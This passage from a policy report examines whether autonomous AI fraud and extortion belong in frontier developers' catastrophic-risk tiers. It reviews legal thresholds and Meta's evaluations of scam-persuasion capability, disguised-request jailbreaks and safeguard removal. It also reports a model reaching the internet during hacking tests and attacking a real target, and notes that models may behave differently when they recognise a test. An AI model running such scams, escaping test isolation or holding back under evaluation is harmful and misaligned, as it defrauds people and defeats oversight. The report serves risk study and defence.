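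- An agent holds separate conversations with 100,000 people over a year and persuades each to invest in a fake platform. On the narrow reading this is 100,000 thefts, each tiny beside the bar.

The third case resembles today's scam industry, and the law is least likely to cover it. Theft can still reach the bar. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft from one company, the exchange Bybit. A model that did the same thing without supervision would very likely meet the definition.

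Lawyers' summaries don't explain what counts as a single incident. Goodwin, a law firm, only restates the requirement that the harm occur in one, and the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* repeats the phrase from New York's law. The New York State Senate adopted the same words as California, but a New York court wouldn't have to give California's discarded draft any weight, so the two states could interpret them differently.

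This matters before anyone loses $1 billion, because the laws concern foreseeable risks. A developer that accepts the narrow reading could leave romance-baiting scams out of its published framework, however large it expects total losses to be. It would need to consider only thefts that could each take more than $1 billion.

### Total harm and attributable harm

Attributable harm is the part of a loss that wouldn't have happened without the AI model. Suppose a syndicate steals $1.2 billion with the model's help and would have stolen $900 million without it. The total is above $1 billion, but the attributable harm is $300 million.

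California's law seems to use the total. A developer's model has to "materially contribute" to a loss of more than $1 billion, and that wording doesn't require the contribution itself to be worth $1 billion. In the example, an extra $300 million is probably a material contribution, so the syndicate's theft could meet the bar if it also met the other conditions.

This is looser than the principle behind the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a recommendation from the governor's expert working group that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. On that principle, $900 million of the $1.2 billion would not count.

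Meta comes closer to the principle with a criterion it calls "net new", which requires an outcome that people can't currently bring about with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. Meta lets an outcome qualify as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can cause it. Fraud could therefore qualify, even though scam compounds took billions of dollars before they had useful language models. If one person with a laptop could run what now takes a division of 300 staff, the crime would be new in cost and in who commits it, even if the total stolen stayed the same.

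The distinction is clearest when agents only replace workers. If they replaced the 261 conversation workers in the Myanmar division and the number of victims stayed the same, the model might come near an end-to-end autonomy threshold, but none of the victims' losses would be attributable to it. The model would cause attributable harm only if the syndicate used the savings to reach more people, or if cheaper labour brought in new criminals.

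AI's contribution to fraud losses is also very hard to measure. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. AI may have caused some of this increase, but so may wider cryptocurrency ownership, the growth of scam compounds, or victims becoming more willing to report. Nobody can separate these effects using the totals alone. Even if AI had caused the entire $4.1 billion increase, that would be about 2% of $200 billion, and it would be spread across several companies' models.

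A strict test of attributable harm also shares a weakness with Meta's old "uniquely enable" standard, since each developer can argue that rivals' models would have enabled the same harm. Every developer could be right that its own model added almost no harm, even if their models together caused a great deal of it. Meta's newer comparison with a world without frontier AI avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much harm one company would prevent by withholding its model.

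### Stolen money as economic damage

One can reasonably argue that even very large frauds aren't catastrophes in the way a ruined power grid would be. When a scammer takes $10,000 from a victim, the money changes hands but nothing is destroyed. On this view, society loses only what criminals spend on committing fraud, what everyone else spends on avoiding it, and the honest trade that people give up because they no longer trust strangers.

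The argument fails under the wording of California's law, which counts "loss of" property as well as damage and lists theft by name. It has more force against OpenAI's phrase "economic damage", because OpenAI doesn't explain whether a transfer of $200 billion from households to criminals would count as $200 billion of damage or a small fraction of that.

Subtracting the thief's gain from the victim's loss would be odd. The money often leaves the victim's country and pays for more scam compounds, bribes and fraud. It also tends to matter more to the victim than to the thief. A retired couple who lose their savings can't earn them again, while another $100,000 changes very little for the owner of a scam compound. The argument for offsetting losses is strongest for fraudulent remote workers, whose employers usually get some real work for the wages they pay.

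A related objection is that financial losses, unlike deaths, can be reversed. This is relevant to Meta's requirement that a catastrophe be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Authorities do stop some fraudulent transfers. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to halt about 3,000 of them, worth $848 million, and froze $562 million (66%).

But in those cases somebody noticed quickly, while a bank could still reach the money. The frozen sum equals about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, and freezing money doesn't by itself return it to the victims. A romance-baiting victim may go on paying for weeks before suspecting anything, by which time the launderers have moved the earlier payments. The $15 billion in bitcoin in the Prince Group case might eventually repay some victims, if the court grants the forfeiture and they can prove their claims. That would come years after the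 losses, and in most scams prosecutors don't gain control of that much money.

So repayment is possible but rare, and victims currently recover little of their money. Faster reporting and better cooperation from exchanges could change that, which makes fraud losses somewhat more remediable than Meta's criterion allows.

### Deaths and forced labour

A bar expressed in money also leaves out the worst harms to some victims. In 2024 the FBI began contacting people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and it reached more than 4,300 that year. About three-quarters didn't yet know the investment was fake, and the FBI referred 42 people for suicide intervention.

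That is about 1% of the people it reached. A $1 billion investment scam at the FBI's average loss would have around 7,300 victims, and at the same rate, about 70 of them would be at comparable risk. California's casualty bar is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a scam large enough to meet the financial bar may come closer to the casualty bar than it appears. The comparison is rough because a referral isn't a death, the intervention may have saved many of these people, and the FBI wasn't contacting a random sample. A court would also face the "single incident" problem here.

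Extorting individuals can cause deaths even when the sums taken are small. US authorities counted at least 12,600 victims of financially motivated sexual extortion between October 2021 and March 2023, most of them boys, and linked the crime to at least 20 suicides. Payments are often a few hundred dollars. Even if every victim had paid $1,000, the total would be $12.6 million, just over 1% of California's dollar bar. An agent that ran this crime at ten times the scale might cause hundreds of deaths while taking far less money than that bar requires.

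Financial losses also don't measure the harm to the scam industry's workers. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Their suffering is part of the industry's total harm, but it's hard to attribute to an AI model, and automation could increase or reduce it. If agents become cheaper than captive workers, syndicates will have less reason to traffic people. But they might still keep the people they already hold and use the agents to find more scam victims.

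## Should autonomous fraud sit in a catastrophic tier or stay with usage policies?

Autonomous fraud only partly fits a catastrophic tier. A fully automated scam campaign would probably meet two of the four criteria Meta uses to choose catastrophic outcomes. It might meet a third, depending on how losses are added up, and it mostly fails the fourth. But usage policies alone leave gaps, especially for models that anyone can download. The most promising alternative is to require developers to have working safeguards before releasing such a model, without requiring them to stop development.

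### Who has argued for and against

Few people have published proposals on this question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from a cybersecurity centre at UC Berkeley, is the most explicit. One of its thresholds applies when AI-assisted methods outpace existing ones at gathering sensitive information or cloning identities "for successful fraud campaigns". This threshold doesn't require autonomy, so a model that gave human fraudsters enough help would reach it. A model that was only good at talking people into fake investments might not reach it, because that doesn't necessarily involve gathering sensitive information or cloning identities.

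Raman and colleagues also argue that developers' frameworks focus too much on single catastrophic events, such as a bioweapon attack, and neglect harms that build up through widespread use of models. They mostly have discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs in mind, but fraud losses build up in the same way.

Other papers treat fraud as a serious risk but don't propose halting a model over it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors of the leading developers examine fraud along with cyberattacks and weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a scenario with groups of fraudulent agents among its tests for severe risks.

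The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the developers' case for a narrow tier. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers safety frameworks most valuable for risks with four features:

- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools already allow.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
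- There is a credible pathway to that harm.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, and typically comes without adequate warning.

The Forum sees agreement forming around three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously against human intentions. Fraud isn't one of them, but the Forum doesn't specifically argue against including it and expects that developers may add other areas.

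A survey of experts gives some support for placing fraud in a catastrophic tier. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including fraud and scams. Catastrophes included outcomes such as more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. Even assuming that companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and fraud wasn't one of them, so its figure was between 5% and 10%.

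That is high for a catastrophe, but these are averages of personal judgments. The category also included plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, so some experts may not have been thinking about money. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic level. That expert put the level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and may be right, but the published loss totals can't confirm it.

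### Meta's four criteria

Meta looks for risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Suppose one person gives an agent a goal, and the agent runs a romance-baiting scam that defrauds 100,000 people. It opens the accounts, holds the conversations, takes the payments and launders the money.

This campaign is **plausible** in Meta's sense, which means Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it. Scam compounds already follow this path with human workers. Payments would be harder to simulate than conversations, but a tester could build a mock bank. No documented scam of this kind has run without people, but Meta doesn't require one, because the outcomes it considers need not reflect what its models can do now.

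Meta sets no dollar figure for catastrophic harm, so whether the campaign qualifies depends on which losses are counted. If it took $10,000 from each of 100,000 victims, the total would be $1 billion, well short of the tens of billions in the Frontier Model Forum's description. The total could reach that range if Meta added up all the campaigns run with one model.

The campaign would also be **net new**, partly because Meta changed the criterion's wording. In 2025 Meta compared the outcome with what "existing tools and resources" allowed, which would include any AI models criminals already had. Fraud could therefore have failed the criterion just because scammers adopted AI early. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so a lone criminal doing the work of an entire scam compound would count as net new.

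It's less clear that today's models provide this much help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports tests on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Current models gave minimal practical help, while open-weight models (which anyone can download) gave substantially more with their safeguards removed. But these tests measured the help a model gives a human criminal, so they are weak evidence about an agent that acts alone.

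The last criterion, **instantaneous or irremediable**, fits autonomous fraud worst. It requires effects that are felt immediately, or that are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. A romance-baiting scam takes weeks per victim, which gives a bank, a platform or the developer time to interrupt it. A victim's loss is often permanent, but the total loss across victims isn't inevitable. If the developer closed the agent's account halfway through a campaign, roughly half the victims might keep their money.

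This changes if the criminal runs a downloaded copy of the model. The developer then has no account to close and can't recall the weights. Banks and platforms could still interfere, but the developer's last useful decision would have been whether to publish the model. So a campaign that clearly fails this criterion with a hosted model could come much closer to meeting it with an open-weight one.

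### Why Meta kept fraud in scope

Meta applies this criterion inconsistently. Its 2026 framework leaves harms that are gradual or can be partly remedied to other safety processes. The main text of the 2025 version has no such sentence. Yet Meta kept long-form fraud as a catastrophic outcome, even though a long-form scam is slow almost by definition.

Meta may think scale can make up for the lack of speed. One of its example abilities is running tens of thousands of accounts at once, which Meta says would allow "simultaneous, large-scale targeting of global victims". An agent working that way might do most of its damage before banks and platforms noticed a pattern. Or Meta may have carried the outcome over from 2025 without checking it against the new sentence.

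The inconsistency matters because Meta may remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria, so it could cite its own sentence as a reason to drop fraud. If it does, it should at least have to explain why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify the risks they leave out. One developer scored 10% on this because it gave no reason for excluding loss of control and automated AI research. Developers that have never listed fraud could reasonably be asked to explain that omission too.

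### What usage policies leave open

A developer that relies on its usage policy can release a model no matter how good it is at fraud. One argument for this approach is that holding the model back would be disproportionate, because a scammer needs the same patience, fluency and memory that honest customers pay for. This is a good argument against a long halt, but a much weaker one against making the developer finish its monitoring system before the release.

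Usage policies also do very little about open-weight models. A licence can forbid fraud, but the developer can't see what a scammer does on his own computer. A release threshold applies before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. When Meta considers publishing a model's weights, it tests the safeguards against adversaries who can retrain the model. If a scammer could easily train the safeguards away, the model should fail that test.

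The usual objection is that scammers can download another company's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can deal with this by judging its model against either a fixed historical standard or the risk that other models already pose. The second comparison gives a more realistic picture of how much harm one company can prevent. But the Forum warns that it can lead to "risk creep", as each developer adds a little to a level of risk that others have already raised. For fraud this could happen quickly, since no single model needs to make a dramatic difference.

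Account bans also often come too late. Date Bait, the fake dating agency in Cambodia, was probably defrauding hundreds of people every month before OpenAI exposed it. Refusals act sooner and work well against a user who openly asks for a scam script, but they are much less effective during the weeks of trust-building, when the messages contain nothing a model should refuse.

### Objections to a catastrophic tier

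One worry is that developers would take a catastrophic tier less seriously if it covered common crime. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets developers put their resources where they matter most. If every new model triggered the tier for fraud, staff might come to treat that finding as a formality, and then treat a finding about biological weapons the same way.

Raman and colleagues see the opposite danger, that developers refine thresholds for exotic risks and neglect the hazards of models already in use. Frameworks can also cover more than catastrophes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks and don't focus only on catastrophes. Meta has yet to publish its fraud threshold, so nobody knows whether such a threshold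 would trigger too often. Dilution seems a serious problem if a fraud finding can stop development as other catastrophic-risk findings can, and a much smaller one if it triggers a milder response.

A second objection is that other companies can contain the harm. Banks can block payments and platforms can close accounts, while nobody can recall a released pathogen. This objection is persuasive for now, because getting accounts and moving money are the stages that limit scammers most, and banks and platforms have the most control there.

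The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to fraud, but for most of the 24 risks they held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible. One expert disagreed about governance bodies and rated them only minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that we don't hold judges responsible for the crimes that people commit.

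It's also unclear how well prepared the banks are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. Fraud was among the five risks companies mentioned most, but only 52% of the finance and insurance firms in the top 100 acknowledged it. A bank can fight fraud without writing about AI, so the other 48% may be well prepared. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies, and a bank has an interest in developers taking more of the responsibility. The researchers report that the bank reviewed the design but didn't influence the analysis.

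The argument from banks would also weaken as models improved. If an agent could open accounts that passed identity checks, and launder money while adapting to banks' controls, it would have beaten the defences that the argument relies on. So a fraud threshold should probably focus more on those abilities than on how charming a model is in conversation.

The third objection is that safeguards against fraud could easily block AI agents that honest businesses use. A sales agent contacts strangers and keeps trying. A debt-collection agent demands money, sets a deadline and warns of consequences. A customer-service agent may use an invented name and ask for account details.

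Suppose a developer hosts a million lawful agents of these kinds and 1,000 fraudulent ones. A filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent agents and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would flag 900 fraudulent agents and 10,000 lawful ones. More than nine out of ten flagged agents would be lawful, so the developer couldn't simply shut down every agent the filter flagged.

Meta faces a similar problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. It carefully defines what it blocks and gives qualified, trusted customers access to the rest. This approach might work even better for fraud, because a debt collector can usually prove that it is a registered business. It would be harder on small firms and sole traders, who have less paperwork.

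### Options between a halt and an account ban

The table compares four intermediate options on the three weaknesses of usage policies.

| Option | Can it delay a release? | Does it reach open-weight models? | Can it act before victims pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tier: safeguards required, but no halt to development | Yes, until the safeguards work | Yes, before the developer publishes the weights | Yes |
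| Duty to report campaigns | No | Rarely, since the developer can't see how people use them | Only for later victims |
| Identity checks for customers who run agents at scale | No | No | Yes |
| Trigger set by observed losses | Only for later models | Only for later models | Only for later victims |

Meta's High level already works much like a middle tier. Raman and colleagues also accept that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt.

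In the Date Bait case, OpenAI would have had to show before release that its safeguards could recognise a scam over a whole conversation. Repeated pressure for larger payments is easier to spot across many messages than in one, so OpenAI might have caught the network sooner. The network could still have switched to another company's model.

If writing persuasive messages were enough to put a model in the middle tier, nearly every current model would be in it. Meeting the tier's requirements would then be a standard condition of release, which might be worthwhile but wouldn't help anyone spot a new danger. Testing how models handle accounts and payments would separate them better.

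**A duty to report campaigns.** The state laws require reports only for much larger harms than Date Bait caused. A broader duty could cover any fraud in which a model ran a whole stage on its own, as Date Bait's receptionist chatbot did. OpenAI published its findings about the network anyway, so the duty would mainly have changed who heard and how soon. The advertising platform, Telegram and the Indonesian police could have received a report within days of its discovery.

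These reports would also improve the evidence. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports don't always specify which models the criminals used or how well existing defences performed. A standard form could require both details. But a company can't report fraud it hasn't looked for, so a duty to report gives companies a reason to monitor less unless somebody checks their monitoring. The auditors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* could do this.

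**Identity checks.** Meta lists identity controls and strict rate limits among its possible safeguards against cyber misuse. A developer could require proof of a real business before letting a customer's agents talk to thousands of strangers. This might have stopped Date Bait's chatbot, if it ran on a hosted model. But the network had invented a dating agency and could probably have faked its registration papers too, and the staff who used ChatGPT by hand would have looked like ordinary users. Checks also wouldn't stop criminals who use stolen access keys, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. They may mainly benefit honest businesses, because a developer that knows its customers can flag fewer of them.

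A developer could tie its threshold to observed losses, committing to stronger safeguards once the fraud losses linked to its model passed a set amount. Raman and colleagues give a similar example for misinformation, in which the threshold is a set increase in how far false content spreads when threat actors use a model. This approach suits fraud better than most catastrophic risks because the early losses serve as a warning.

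If Date Bait caused losses of $60 million a year, as guessed earlier, it would have reached a $10 million trigger in two months. But applying the trigger would have required a reliable count of the losses, which OpenAI didn't have. A developer would also have an incentive to dispute every case in which the criminals used several models.

Observed losses would probably work better as a second step. Meta already plans to add risks revealed by serious incidents and near misses if they meet its four criteria. A developer could put fraud in a middle tier now and move it to the catastrophic tier if reported losses showed that safeguards, banks and platforms were failing to contain it.

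## How could a fraud and extortion threshold be tested?

Meta has tested how well its models can keep up a scam conversation, but it hasn't set a score that would delay a release. In the test, a language model plays the victim, and the conversation ends after at most five turns. An end-to-end threshold would also have to cover weeks of contact, managing accounts, taking payment and laundering the money. The most practical way to test these steps is probably a closed simulation, checked against data from human volunteers.

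### A number for hacking and a promise for fraud

Meta first tests hacking with simple challenges in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates it moderate risk or lower and requires no further hacking tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't release it until harder tests on realistic targets are complete.

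A model can clear the 75% bar with a much lower success rate per attempt. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 13% success rate would be enough, because the chance of failing ten times in a row would be 0.87^10, or about 25%. The bar can therefore flag models that succeed only occasionally, which is what Meta wants from a first test.

Meta has not yet published the thresholds it promised for Cyber 3, its fraud and extortion outcome, so no score on a fraud test automatically stops it from releasing a model.

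### The Muse Spark test

Meta reported its first results for Cyber 3 in its April 2026 safety report on the model Muse Spark. Meta hired an outside company, Charlemagne Labs, to study the costs and staffing of the main kinds of scam. Charlemagne found that AI could help scammers most with tasks such as automated hacking and research on targets, rather than with social engineering (manipulating people). Meta still tested social engineering because its other tests didn't cover it.

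The model being tested plays the attacker and tries to get the victim to take an action, such as clicking a link or installing software. The victim has secret instructions to be sceptical, so that the attacker has to explain away doubts without making claims that the victim could disprove. The 852 scenarios cover eight types of target, seven categories of scam and seven actions. The attacker can't browse the web, run code or use any other tool.

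Another language model then scores each attacker from 0 to 100 on three things: how human and convincing its messages are, whether its story stays consistent, and how many of the five turns it remains plausible. The overall score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 20 give about 50 instead of 60.

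| Model | Overall score | Share of scenarios in which it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 57.3 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 92.3% |
| GLM-5 | 52.5 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 47.2 | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 | 100% |

Muse Spark's 3.3-point lead over Kimi K2.5 is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. A length limit cut off half of Kimi's replies, which Meta acknowledges may have lowered Kimi's score. Meta also used Gemini 3.0 Pro as the judge and victim for the four open-weight models but Gemini 3.1 Pro for Muse Spark, because the older version was no longer available. If the newer version was slightly easier to deceive or scored more generously, that could account for the lead.

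The scores also leave out scenarios in which a model refused to take part. Muse Spark's score therefore covers about 586 of the 852 scenarios, while DeepSeek's covers all of them. If Muse Spark refused the crudest scams and accepted the subtle ones, its score reflects a different mix of scams from DeepSeek's. Meta's framework allows the company to test a version trained not to refuse, which would have avoided this problem.

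A more basic limitation is that none of the three measures records whether the victim did what the attacker wanted, so a model could score well by being pleasant and consistent without ever succeeding. The sceptical victim usefully puts pressure on the attacker, but a real scammer would often drop a sceptical target for someone more trusting, so the test measures performance on the people a scam centre would be least interested in.

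### Refusals with and without safeguards

The 68.8% figure is for Muse Spark without the safeguards that Meta adds to its products. In the Meta AI assistant, where filters and other controls surround the model, Meta found that compliance fell to between 0.1% and 0.4%, or roughly one to three of the 852 scenarios. GPT-5.4 complied in 0.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 0.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 13.1%, sometimes after first refusing. In its charts, Meta calls this the "attack success rate", which is a bit misleading because it counts conversations in which the model agreed to play the scammer, whether or not the scam worked.

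The low figures are good evidence that Meta AI refuses when people openly ask it to act as a scammer. They are weaker evidence of how it responds to a criminal who hides the purpose, for example by setting up the model as the receptionist of a dating agency. Meta tested disguised requests on a different set of 600 prompts, about hacking and other cyber misuse. Meta AI's thinking mode complied with 2.0% of the prompts in their plain form, but for 8.2% of them, at least one of 22 standard disguises worked. Disguised scam requests might be even harder to catch, because much of a scam is friendly conversation.

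The safeguards also disappear if Meta publishes a model's weights. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from the Muse family that people can run on their own computers (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). For an open-weight model, the 68.8% is closer to the relevant figure than the 0.4%, and even the 68.8% is optimistic because a criminal could retrain the model to refuse less.

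### Why Meta found no high risk

Meta gives two main reasons for not rating Muse Spark high risk under Cyber 3. First, Muse Spark scored level with, or only slightly above, models that anyone could already download. Second, Charlemagne's analysis of how scams make money indicated that a small gain in social engineering wouldn't produce the "step change" in scale that a catastrophe would require. Meta says the safeguards reduce the risk further, but it didn't rely on them for the rating.

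The comparison with downloadable models doesn't fit well with Meta's own framework, which uses a world without frontier AI as its baseline. A scammer with Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5 is already better off than one in that world, so matching those models doesn't show that the risk is low.

The argument from Charlemagne's analysis is stronger. It fits the evidence from scam-centre workers and Meta's investigations that the conversation isn't what limits the crime. But it also makes the test less useful, because a model could become dangerous by getting better at something other than conversation. Meta's documents differ on what that would be. The April report mentions hacking and research on targets, the framework's examples are managing accounts and moving money, and Meta's investigators in August emphasised access to the financial system.

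Meta tested hacking thoroughly. Its model Muse Spark failed to complete any of ten multi-stage intrusions in 20 attempts at each. That supports a moderate rating for scams that begin with a break-in, but it's irrelevant to whether a model could open bank accounts.

### Later Muse models

In July 2026 Meta reported a score of 5.1 for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on what it describes as the same 852 scenarios and the same three measures. GPT-5.5 scored 1.2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.7. The drop in Meta's score is hard to take literally. It would mean that the model lost more than nine-tenths of its ability to deceive people within a few months, while its score on one public set of hacking challenges, with a single attempt at each, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%.

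Meta doesn't explain the drop where it reports the score. In April it warned that scores are comparable only if the maximum number of turns stays the same, so it may have allowed longer conversations. But longer conversations alone can't explain much of the drop. If a model scored 80 for believability and 80 for consistency, its score for sustained turns would have to be about 0.02 out of 100 to bring the overall score down to 5.1.

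It seems more likely that refusals were counted as zeros. According to the text, the comparison models are open-weight and scored only on scenarios they didn't refuse. But the chart shows three models with safeguards, and such models refuse nearly all requests of this kind. If Muse Spark 1.1 did as well as its predecessor on the scenarios it didn't refuse, an overall score of 5.1 would mean that it took part in about 9% of them all. This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't fit Meta's description of the scoring.

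Either way, nobody should use the two scores to show that the risk has fallen. When it introduced these reports, Meta promised to explain "where our evaluations fell short", and a change of scale this large needs that kind of explanation.

Another version, Muse Spark Contemplating, refused all the social-engineering prompts. Meta tested it only inside Meta AI with the safeguards on, so Meta couldn't measure its ability and published no score. Testing it this way is reasonable for a model available only through Meta's own assistant, but a perfect refusal rate can leave a developer knowing nothing about what the model could do without safeguards.

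Meta's newest models are Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that, with protections in place, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower for cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. The cybersecurity rating covers the whole domain, not fraud specifically. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a full report with additional safety evaluations and mentioned a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the rules for Cyber 3 may have changed since April.

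### What five turns leave untested

A romance-baiting scammer has to remember the victim's family, job and worries for weeks, and to recover after a bad conversation. Meta advertises two Muse Wonder features that serve much the same purposes. One carries details from one conversation to the next, and the other keeps the model working towards a goal when a task gets hard. Honest users want these features too. A five-turn test would be too short to detect either of them.

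**Accounts.** The simulated victim always receives the message, but a real platform may close the sender's account first. An agent that loses every account within an hour isn't much use to a scammer, however well it writes. In the first half of 2025, Meta disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to scam centres on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to its *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025).

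The test ends with a click or an installation, so it doesn't cover payment or laundering. The agent never has to explain a blocked transfer, decide whether to allow a withdrawal, or move money past a bank's controls.

The test probably leaves out extortion too, since Meta describes all seven of the test's categories as scams. A model's success at winning over a sceptic is weak evidence of how well it would set a ransom or negotiate with a company under threat.

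### Trials with human volunteers

The most direct way to test persuasion is to have an agent talk to volunteers. The seven-day romance-baiting trial, which 22 people completed, showed that researchers can do this without harming anyone. A larger trial could last four weeks and use real but limited stakes. Researchers might pay each volunteer $100 at the start, let the agent try to talk them into "investing" it, and return the money at the end.

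Such a trial could still overstate a model's success in real scams, because volunteers who know they are in a study may trust a stranger more than usual and may be careless with money they have only just received. It could also understate that success, because an ethics committee would probably exclude people who are recently bereaved, very lonely or in debt, and these may be the people a scammer would most like to find.

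Sample size is a bigger problem. Suppose human scammers persuade 2% of volunteers and an agent persuades 4%. Researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A company of Meta's size could recruit more than 2,000 people for a month, but not for every release. Muse Spark 1.3, released in September 2026, was the fourth Muse Spark model in five months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), so a trial could easily finish after the model it tested was out of date.

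Extortion is harder to test on volunteers because it works by frightening people. Companies could instead provide professional negotiators who know they are facing an AI agent and play victims of data theft. This would show whether the agent can respond to delay, doubt and requests for proof, but it would show much less about how a small charity with no negotiator would react.

### A closed simulation

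A closed simulation would let an agent attempt the entire crime without real victims. Testers would build copies of a messaging platform, a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange, fill them with simulated people, and give the agent a goal and a starting budget. They could speed up the clock so that six weeks of contact took a day. The agent would have to open accounts, replace them when the platform closed them, hold conversations, take payments and move the money. Testers could then measure how much money it collected and spent.

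Making the copies realistic would be hard. Any agent would look dangerous against a mock bank that approves every account, and harmless against one that blocks everything. Real banks and platforms would have to help set the controls, and they'd want to keep the details secret so that criminals couldn't use them. The security company Irregular already keeps the hacking challenges it runs for Meta private.

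Defences also change, so testers would have to keep updating the simulation. In August 2026, for example, Meta (2026) previewed Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that uses a model on the user's phone to warn about likely scam messages. If a third of real users turned it on, a third of the simulated victims should have it too.

Testers need to check that simulated victims behave like real people. They could run the volunteer trial first, then adjust the simulation until its victims comply about as often as the volunteers did, and for similar reasons. Otherwise, the simulation might measure how well one language model can manipulate another, which could be much easier or much harder than manipulating a human.

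The agent may also realise that the bank is fake. Meta treats this as a general danger in testing, since a model that recognises a test might not behave as it would in real use. It could refuse, hold back, or take risks it wouldn't take with real money.

The simulation must be isolated from outside systems. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described how Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public internet during hacking tests and compromised a real target. An agent that escaped from a fraud test could take money from real people. Testers should confirm that the simulation is isolated before they remove the model's refusals, and stop the agent immediately if it contacts anything outside.

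### Testing single bottlenecks

Testing only the stages that now limit the crime would be cheaper. A developer could check whether an agent can keep 1,000 accounts open on a mock platform for a month, pass identity checks at a mock bank, or move money between accounts without triggering an alert. These tests have clear results and don't require simulating a romance scam.

But a model that succeeds at separate tasks can't necessarily combine them. Meta reported that in the April hacking tests, Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 single-skill challenges at least once in 20 attempts but completed none of the ten longer attacks. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten, once in 20 attempts. Meta also recorded how far it got in the others. It gained an initial foothold in six scenarios, up from three for Muse Spark, and moved deeper into the network in four, up from none. A fraud simulation could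 report partial progress in the same way, so readers could see an agent getting closer to completing a whole scam before it did.

Single-stage tests may fit Meta's current definition of Cyber 3 better than a full simulation, since automating one stage can be enough to meet the definition if it allows the scam to grow. For an end-to-end autonomy threshold, these tests work best as an early warning. A model that passes them would go on to the full simulation, much as a model that clears Meta's simple hacking challenges goes on to harder ones.

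### Triggers from threat reports

Developers could also rely on evidence of what criminals have done. A threshold might apply once investigators document a campaign in which a model handled every stage, or once two unrelated groups have automated the same limiting stage. This evidence avoids disputes about whether a test was realistic, because it comes from campaigns involving real victims, banks and platforms.

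This evidence arrives late, and it can miss criminals who run downloaded models, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. Meta sensibly plans to update a model's safety report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident, but by then the model is already in use.

| Method | Stages it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with volunteers | Building trust and asking for small payments | Too slow and expensive for every release, and leaves out the most vulnerable people |
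| Closed simulation | All of them | Depends on realistic victims, banks and platforms |
| Single-bottleneck tests | One at a time, especially accounts and money | Doesn't show whether the model can combine stages |
| Threat reports | Any that investigators can see | Comes after the harm and misses most hidden campaigns |

A developer would do best to combine these methods. Single-bottleneck tests are cheap enough to run on every model, and only models that pass them would need the simulation. Occasional volunteer trials could keep the simulated victims realistic, and threat reports could show which stages the tests have missed.

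### Complete runs and yield per dollar

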